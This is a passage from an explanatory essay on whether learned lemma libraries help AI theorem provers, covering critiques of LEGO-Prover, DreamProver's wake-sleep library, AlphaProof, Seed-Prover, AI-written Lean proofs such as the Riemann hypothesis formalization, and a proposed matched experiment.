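Other researchers have given language models a library that grows as the models work. LEGO-Prover, an influential early example, turns informal proofs into formal ones that the proof assistant Isabelle can check. One part requests lemmas that might help with a problem, retrieves similar ones from the library, and writes a proof. Another part, running in parallel, proves the requested lemmas and generalizes existing ones. Its designers reported that LEGO-Prover solved 50% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, compared with 39.3% for Draft-Sketch-Prove, a separate, simpler system with no library.

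Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined LEGO-Prover's published logs in 2024. The system had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only about 6% of them appeared in the prompts that led to successful proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof, and it appeared in two. In a small test on 12 problems, a version that couldn't share lemmas between problems solved only one fewer than the original.

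The system did use its lemmas, but nearly always for the problem that had prompted them. In one case, it proved that for every n, the product of 2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k) for k from 0 to n − 1 equals

3^(2^n) − 2^(2^n)

For n = 2, this correctly gives 5 × 13 = 81 − 16. The lemma appeared almost unchanged in the final proof of one problem, but few others seem likely to need it.

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) found another explanation for LEGO-Prover's reported advantage, which is that it used more computing. Earlier comparisons had given LEGO-Prover and Draft-Sketch-Prove the same number of attempts, but each LEGO-Prover attempt used about 6 times as much computing with GPT-4o and about 14 times as much with o3-mini, mostly because of the part of the system that works on the library.

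*Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to more models. The table gives the share of miniF2F problems solved. Some rows use just 10% or 20% of the test set, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
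| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 30.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 29.0% | 15.7% |

At equal cost, LEGO-Prover was clearly ahead only with Llama 3.1. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then ran LEGO-Prover with Llama 3.1 on the full test set without letting it share lemmas between problems. It solved 30.9%, compared with 29.0% with sharing, so reuse can't explain that advantage either.

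The same study tested AgentOptimizer, which builds a library of Python functions for solving word problems. It did reuse its functions, but it was no more accurate than a model without them and cost more to run. A library must be reused to help across problems, but reuse doesn't guarantee a benefit.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ask that future studies give the baseline an equal computing budget and measure how often the system reuses what it stores. They do not conclude that language models can't learn libraries. In the 2025 paper, they also suspected that models are poor at writing general theorems and would do better with libraries made by people.

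### DreamProver's library of fewer than 100 lemmas

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), released in April 2026, is a direct response to these problems. Xujie Si, who co-authored all three critiques, helped lead the project. The system alternates between a wake stage, which collects experience, and a sleep stage, which turns that experience into a small library.

In the wake stage, a language model attempts up to 100 training problems, starting with an empty library. If it can't prove a problem directly, it sketches a proof, turns the gaps into separate theorems and tries to prove those, up to three levels deep. The system saves the intermediate theorems it proves.

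In the sleep stage, the model describes each saved theorem in words, and a clustering algorithm groups similar descriptions. The model then proposes more general lemmas that would help prove the theorems in each group. A lemma enters the library only if the system can prove it in Lean. The system removes near-duplicates and, when the library is full, the lemmas it has used least. After five cycles, the library is small enough to include in every prompt, so the system doesn't need premise selection.

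The main baseline was Hilbert, an agent that also breaks theorems into smaller ones but doesn't carry lemmas over to new problems. The table compares the two systems on new test problems, both using GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Area | Test problems | Solved by Hilbert | Solved by DreamProver | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used in tests | Total uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 154 | 89 | 104 | 41 | 35 | 93 |
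| Number theory | 106 | 16 | 37 | 75 | 29 | 37 |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 17 | 26 | 39 | 19 | 23 |

Averaged over three language models, DreamProver solved 20% more inequality problems than Hilbert, 114% more in number theory and 50% more in combinatorics.

Most of the lemmas in its library are well-known theorems. The inequality library includes Hölder's inequality and Nesbitt's inequality, which states that for positive a, b and c,

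a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2

The number theory library includes Fermat's little theorem and Dirichlet's theorem that there are infinitely many primes of the form a + kn when a and n have no common factor. Dirichlet's theorem has a long proof, so DreamProver probably proved it by citing a version already in Mathlib. In such cases, the library gives the model a convenient form of a theorem people had already named and formalized.

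### Whether DreamProver answers the critiques

DreamProver learned its lemmas on one set of problems and reused them on another, where they appear in about 70% of its successful proofs. Reuse was strongest for inequalities, where each lemma that was used appeared 2.7 times on average. In number theory and combinatorics the average was only about 1.2 or 1.3, so most of the lemmas used there appeared only once.

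Zhang and colleagues also tested the system without its library, and it solved 55 of the inequality problems instead of 104. When they replaced the sleep stage with a single round of lemma collection and retrieval, similar to LEGO-Prover, it solved 61. A version that built its library in one pass, without repeated cycles, solved 76. These results are much better evidence that a library helps than LEGO-Prover's were, because the language model and the problems stayed the same.

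The evidence on computing use is less complete. DreamProver produced fewer tokens than Hilbert on the test problems, but building its library also takes computing. When training on 100 problems in each area is included, the published averages imply that the two systems' totals were about equal for inequalities and number theory. In combinatorics, DreamProver's total was over 40% higher, roughly 36 million tokens compared with 25 million, because the tokens used in training were spread over only 43 test problems. The average per problem would fall if the same library served more problems. These figures also leave out input tokens, which Berlot-Attwell and colleagues included, even though DreamProver adds its whole library to every prompt.

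Zhang and colleagues don't give a token count for the run without a library. That run failed more often, so it probably used more of its permitted attempts and produced at least as many tokens during the tests as the run with one. Adding the tokens used in training would increase its budget by roughly a third. This seems unlikely to raise its score from 55 to 104, but a run with the larger budget would settle the question.

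The comparison with Hilbert is weaker because Zhang and colleagues limited Hilbert to two levels of decomposition to control its cost. Under that limit, Hilbert solved 5% to 12% of PutnamBench's number theory problems, depending on the language model, while DreamProver solved 24% to 29%. With its full budget, Hilbert solves 70% of the entire benchmark, according to results that Requena and colleagues collected.

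AxProverBase, a simple loop of attempts and error messages, may be a better baseline. It solved 54.7% of PutnamBench with no learned library and produced an average of about 0.4 million output tokens per problem, while DreamProver with GPT-5.3-Codex produced about 0.9 million on the number theory problems. This doesn't show that AxProverBase is the stronger system, because the two used different language models and number theory may be harder than the benchmark as a whole. But AxProverBase might gain little from DreamProver's lemmas, and researchers could test this by adding them to its prompt.

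On balance, DreamProver answers the objection about reuse and largely answers the one about computing, at least for inequalities. It does not show that a machine can find good lemmas without human help, because the language model that proposed them had been trained on human texts that discuss Nesbitt's inequality. A simple control would be to ask the model once for 41 useful inequalities, have it prove them, and use them as the library. If the prover also solved about 104 problems with this library, the wake and sleep stages would have added little to what the model had already learned in training.

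### Having a lemma, choosing it and remembering it

A library can raise a prover's score because the prover has lemmas at all, because people chose good ones, or because the prover had already been trained to use them. Separating these effects takes several comparisons, each using the same amount of compute.

| Comparison | Effect it measures |
|---|---|
| No stored lemmas, or lemmas the prover found itself | Having lemmas |
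| Lemmas the prover found itself, or the same number of human lemmas | Human choice |
| Both comparisons repeated with a pretrained model and with a network that starts from random weights | Knowledge from pretraining |

Pretraining can make the first two effects look smaller than they are. A model with no stored lemmas may still have learned Nesbitt's inequality in pretraining and can prove it again inside a longer proof, so removing the library doesn't remove the lemma. When the same model builds a library, it tends to reproduce lemmas from its pretraining that people had already chosen, which makes its library resemble the human one it is meant to be compared with. A network that starts from random weights has no pretraining to draw on in either case.

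DreamProver's run without a library comes closest to the first comparison, and it suggests that even a strong pretrained model does better when it can cite lemmas that have already been checked. Ota and colleagues' agent found lemmas that helped GPT models in propositional logic. This is better evidence that useful lemmas need not come from people, although propositional logic is a very simple area.

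Testing on problems from areas that are less common in training data could reduce the influence of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Lean libraries for machine learning theory that are separate from Mathlib. GPT-5.3-Codex alone solved 59 of 122 problems, even with the relevant axioms and theorems in its prompt, and DreamProver solved 95. But DreamProver also broke problems into parts and corrected its errors, which the model alone did not, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the library. Running DreamProver on these problems without its lemmas would be more informative than the run on inequalities, where the model had already learned most of the classic results.

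The effect of having people choose the lemmas is the hardest to estimate from these experiments. Kaliszyk and Urban kept every human-named theorem in the pool, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare their library with a human-selected one of the same size. Both studies show that extra lemmas can help, but neither measures how much worse a prover would perform if it had to choose all of its lemmas itself.

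## Comparison with provers trained on human libraries

The strongest provers of 2026 can cite human libraries and have also learned from human mathematical writing. One of them, Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with guidance from a mathematician. The hardest arithmetic theorem Minimo proved in its tests was s(n) + m = s(n + m). But the two kinds of prover differ in many ways besides the library, so the gap between their results is a poor measure of a library's value.

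### The human inputs to AlphaProof

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, learned from people in separate stages, which makes their contribution easier to see than in most systems:

1. A neural network learned from code and mathematical text.
2. It then trained on about 300,000 examples of proof steps that people had written for Mathlib.
3. Finally, it practiced by reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal statements.

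The statements in the last stage began as about a million problems in ordinary language. As *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes, a system based on Google's Gemini model translated them into Lean, producing about 80 statements per problem on average. An inaccurate translation can still be useful for practice, as long as it is well-formed and the prover has some chance of proving it.

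AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning algorithm (Google DeepMind, 2024). Only the reinforcement learning resembles self-play. The prover searches for a proof, Lean checks it, and the network learns from the result without a human solution.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also acts partly as a conjecturer, generating millions of variants of the problem and learning from them while it works on the original. If the problem is to find every function with some property, for instance, a variant might add the assumption that the function is increasing. But the variants all start from a problem that a person wrote, while Minimo's conjecturer starts from the axioms.

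At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the competition's hardest problem. Together with AlphaGeometry2, it scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

In the DeepHOL experiments, human proofs added only a few percentage points once the prover had another way to find premises. The examples from Mathlib may similarly have helped AlphaProof mainly to get started. The DeepHOL experiments don't show how much AlphaProof gained from its first stage, pretraining on text, because DeepHOL's networks had no such pretraining.

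### Very different scores with the same library

AlphaProof solved 56% of the competition problems in PutnamBench, using about 500 TPU-days per problem (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance, introduced a prover that solved 88% with less computing. The prover also solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours.

Given a theorem in Lean, one of Seed-Prover's models writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Another turns the prose into a Lean outline that states the lemmas but leaves their proofs blank. A Lean agent then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If the agent disproves one, the system revises the outline. If the agent can neither prove nor disprove a lemma, the system writes a prose proof and an outline for that lemma, repeating the process on any lemmas still unresolved, down to a fixed depth.

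The agent keeps each lemma it proves and can cite it in the rest of the attempt, so it has a small temporary library in addition to Mathlib. ByteDance trained the outlining model to produce at least three lemmas per outline, because an outline helps only if its hardest lemma is easier than the original theorem.

The table compares Seed-Prover 1.5 with an earlier version and with Goedel-Prover-V2, another Lean prover. FATE-H problems are at the level of honors or graduate courses, and FATE-X problems are at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond.

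| System | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| Seed-Prover 1.0 | 50% | 35% | 9% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, Lean agent only | 54% | 57% | 10% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, complete system | 88% | 80% | 33% |

All of these systems could cite Mathlib, so access to it can't explain why their scores range from 13% to 88%. The models, training and computing budgets all differed. Even the last two rows don't isolate the value of the prose proofs, because the complete system also makes separate attempts at every lemma.

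Seed-Prover searched Mathlib about ten times per attempt on the graduate exercises in FATE-H, but only once or twice on Putnam problems. A library may therefore matter more for graduate exercises, which often depend on a specific theorem that someone has already proved, than for competition problems, which typically need ingenuity with a few familiar facts.

Later in training, the agent used its search tool less often and solved more problems. ByteDance attributes this to the model having learned some of what it used to look up. If so, part of the library would remain in the network's parameters even if the search tool were removed.

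The training problems came from public data sets and from textbooks that ByteDance had formalized, including some from the Graduate Texts in Mathematics series. ByteDance removed problems that the model had already solved more than three times in preliminary attempts and those it couldn't solve with any form of prompt. A self-play system selects among its own conjectures in much the same way, but the problems ByteDance used were written by people.

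### Libraries written by AI

In August 2026, Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days and worked largely on its own. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the task was to formalize known mathematics, most of which existed only in books and papers.

Claude used Prove2Me, a platform that arranges statements in a single tree and records which proofs depend on which statements. This lets many AI agents work in parallel and build on one another's results. By Anthropic's count, the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, each for use within a single file. The proof is about 13 million lines long, which DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that helped build the platform, puts at more than five times the size of Mathlib.

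A pretrained model can therefore write lemmas on the scale of a human library in days. This weakens the idea that such a model needs people to write formal lemmas for it first. However, the lemmas may not match a human library in quality, since Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Claude also knew what to formalize because people had already worked out the proof.

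AI systems have begun to write definitions too. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The proof is in Tau Ceti, a Lean library that AI systems write. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, of which around 5,600 contain the essential definitions. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit none of the regular families. Mathlib does not yet have definitions for most of the sporadic groups.

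Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement is right. A mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the classification false, in which case Axiom's system could not have proved it.

This suggests how a machine could test definitions that nobody has reviewed, but the test relies on knowing which theorem should hold. In this case, people had already established the classification, but a prover trained from axioms alone has no such theorem for checking the definitions it invents.

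Tau Ceti also extends Mathlib instead of replacing it. According to its project page, AI systems write and review its code, but people control the roadmaps that direct the work, and a program checks for new versions of Mathlib every hour.

The definitions humans have written still limit what some projects can state. At the time of Buzzard's post, formally stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, took over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard's impression was that OpenAI had published the papers before some of the formalizations were finished.

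### What the Riemann proof takes from Mathlib

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to the interactive map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof were correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

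The proof depends on Mathlib most clearly for its statement. The Riemann zeta function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

when the real part of s is greater than 1, and it extends to every other complex number except 1. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis has three conditions: ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1. The conclusion is that the real part of s is 1/2.

Stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean requires definitions of the complex numbers, the infinite sum that defines the zeta function, and the function's extension beyond the region where that sum converges. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people added the theory of zeta and L-functions to Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis and a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions.

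*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows how much the statement alone depends on. Alpöge and Claude proved five theorems, including the analogue of the Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family related to the zeta function. A file containing only the five statements and everything they depend on has 51,692 declarations, which are definitions, theorems and other named items, some of them generated automatically by Lean. The file with the full proof has 1,468,418.

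About 3.5% of the declarations are needed only to define what the theorems mean, and almost all of these come from Mathlib and Lean's core library. The other 96.5% consists of what Claude wrote and any further Mathlib results that the proof cites. The build includes 8,322 Mathlib files, but this count doesn't show how much of that 96.5% comes from Mathlib, because a build can include files that the proof doesn't use. Sutherland has published the exported proof, so someone could count the Mathlib lemmas it uses by comparing its names with Mathlib's.

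The proof directly imports only one library, Mathlib, and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Claude therefore had to formally prove everything the argument needed that Mathlib lacked. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the main components. They include long chains of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions called automorphic forms from one setting to another, and Galois representations, which encode the symmetries of solutions to equations.

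People developed these concepts over decades, mostly in papers rather than in Lean. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge explains that he had also been combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to a similar situation for the full problem. Claude then went far beyond him, suggesting, for example, that the chain of theta lifts be about √X long for a sum over numbers up to X. The argument descends from one that Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers.

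The Riemann proof is strong evidence that a prover can go far beyond the lemmas in its formal library. But Claude had learned a great deal of human mathematics from text, so the proof is not evidence that a prover can succeed without it.

The proof's length is also a poor guide to how much had to be added to Mathlib. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the new proof passed every check. It is about 1/230 as long as the original and around 3% as long as Mathlib.

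That might mean that Mathlib already contained most of what the proof needed, or that the shorter version packs a lot of mathematics into each line. Counting the Mathlib lemmas in the shorter proof would help show which. The count would be easier to interpret than one from the original, because the shorter proof has fewer duplicated arguments.

### STP and Minimo

Unlike Claude and Seed-Prover, STP, which Dong and Ma introduced in 2025, learns mainly from statements it writes itself. This makes it a closer counterpart to Minimo. Chen and Li describe STP's conjecturer as taking an existing theorem and writing a slightly harder one. For example, such a conjecturer might turn "the sum of two even numbers is even" into "the sum of any number of even numbers is even".

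| | Minimo | STP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | Random parameters | Pretrained language models |
| Source of statements | Typing rules and axioms | Changes to existing theorems |
| Target difficulty | Least likely tenth of proofs found | Barely provable by the current prover |
| Guard against dull statements | None | Filters for inelegant conjectures |
| Library it can cite | None beyond the axioms | Human library |

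Human taste influences STP's conjectures through the theorems it starts from and the filters. Pretraining probably adds to this influence, because a model trained on textbooks assigns higher probability to statements that resemble their theorems. STP still needed the filters, which suggests that pretraining alone does not keep a conjecturer from drifting towards artificial complexity.

In Chen and Li's growth theorem, the choice of starting theorems affects only the constant at the front of the formula. If two loops had the same growth factor, starting one from human theorems would give it a head start but not a higher growth rate. At the 10% growth per round in the earlier example, a loop that started a thousand times behind would reach the other's starting point after a little over 70 rounds.

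The real difference could be larger. A pretrained prover may generalize to a wider range of nearby theorems, which would change the graph and therefore the growth factor. The human theorems may also lie in a region that a loop starting from the axioms would take far longer to reach than the count suggests.

### Everything else that differs

A system such as AlphaProof or Seed-Prover has a human library and many other advantages over a bare-axiom prover, including a larger network. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, the weakest of the Lean provers in the table above, has 32 billion parameters, nearly 4,000 times as many as Minimo's 8.45 million.

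The difference in computing is even larger. Minimo's experiments took 12 GPU-days in total. At 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof's attempts on the 660 problems in PutnamBench would have taken about 330,000 TPU-days, not counting training. GPUs and TPUs are not equivalent, but no plausible conversion between them would account for a ratio of more than 20,000.

Library-trained provers also practice on far more problems. Each Minimo run attempted 1,000 conjectures, compared with AlphaProof's 80 million formal statements. And Lean's tactics can carry out long calculations in one step, while Minimo has to find each rewrite separately.

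Minimo's scores are on a different scale from those of provers trained on human libraries. Its arithmetic has no real numbers, functions or sets, so most Putnam problems can't be stated in it. Adding the missing definitions would make a common test possible, but it would also give Minimo part of a human library.

A large gap would therefore be likely even if the library had no value. Estimating the effect of each advantage separately and subtracting it from the total gap would also be a mistake, because the advantages interact. In DeepHOL, for example, the value of human proofs depended on whether the prover had another way to find premises. Similarly, a large library may be nearly useless to a network too small to choose among its lemmas but very valuable to a bigger one.

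Minimo's small scale also limits the negative conclusions that its results can support. A prover trained from axioms alone might achieve more with as much computing power as AlphaProof used.

### A matched experiment

Isolating the effect of the human library would require several provers that differ only in the library. They would have the same network with random starting parameters, and the same axioms, tactics, premise selection method and amount of computing. Elementary number theory would suit this comparison because it has a deep human library but needs fairly few definitions.

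| Run | Definitions | Lemmas it can cite | Proofs it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | Human | None | Its own |
| Self-built lemmas | Human | Its own, up to a fixed number | Its own |
| Human lemmas | Human | The same number of human ones | Its own |
| Human proofs | Human | The same human ones | Human ones and its own |
| Self-built library | Its own | Its own, up to the same number | Its own |

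Comparing each run with the one above it, down to "Human proofs", would show in turn the effects of storing lemmas, having people choose them, and learning from human proofs. Comparing the two self-built runs would show the effect of human definitions. All runs would use the same test theorems, with definitions expanded into the basic language where necessary.

A human library supplies practice problems as well as premises, which could confound the comparison. If only some runs could practice on human lemmas, any advantage they had might come from better problems rather than better premises. The simplest solution is for every run to invent its own practice problems and use any human lemmas only as premises.

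The human library must also not contain the answers to the test. To avoid this, Kaliszyk and Urban excluded lemmas that came from a theorem's own human proof. In this comparison, the researchers would need to remove the test theorems, close variants of them and any lemmas whose main purpose is to prove them. They could also add test statements drawn at random.

A prover that builds its own library must use compute to find its lemmas, while a prover trained on a human library is given them. Counting that compute would show how much work the human library saves. To test whether human lemmas are also better, the researchers could give a new prover the lemmas that an earlier one found, without counting the compute used to find them.

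Success rates at a single compute budget would not show how the advantage of human lemmas changes as theorems get harder. Suppose the run with human lemmas solves 30% of the test theorems after 10 GPU-days and 50% after 100. If the run with self-built lemmas needs 50 and 500 GPU-days to reach the same scores, the human library reduces the compute needed by a factor of five at both scores, and a larger computer could make up for its absence. If it needs 50 and 10,000 GPU-days, the factor grows from 5 to 100, and the human choice of lemmas might be indispensable in practice for still harder theorems.

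The test would have to be much larger than Minimo's ten arithmetic theorems. With 500 theorems and success rates near 50%, chance typically shifts the difference between two independent scores by about three percentage points, so a difference of two or three points would mean little. The comparison would also need several runs with different random seeds, because a lucky early lemma could affect everything the prover finds later.

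Network size needs to vary too. If human lemmas made no difference to a network as small as Minimo's, that might be because the network was too small to pick out the useful ones. Repeating all five runs with networks 10 and 100 times larger would show whether the human library's advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

The same experiment with a pretrained model would be easier to run but answer a narrower question. Given how quickly Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, it could probably rebuild many of Mathlib's lemmas if it could not cite them. The extra computation would mainly measure how much computation it takes to write known mathematics in Lean again.
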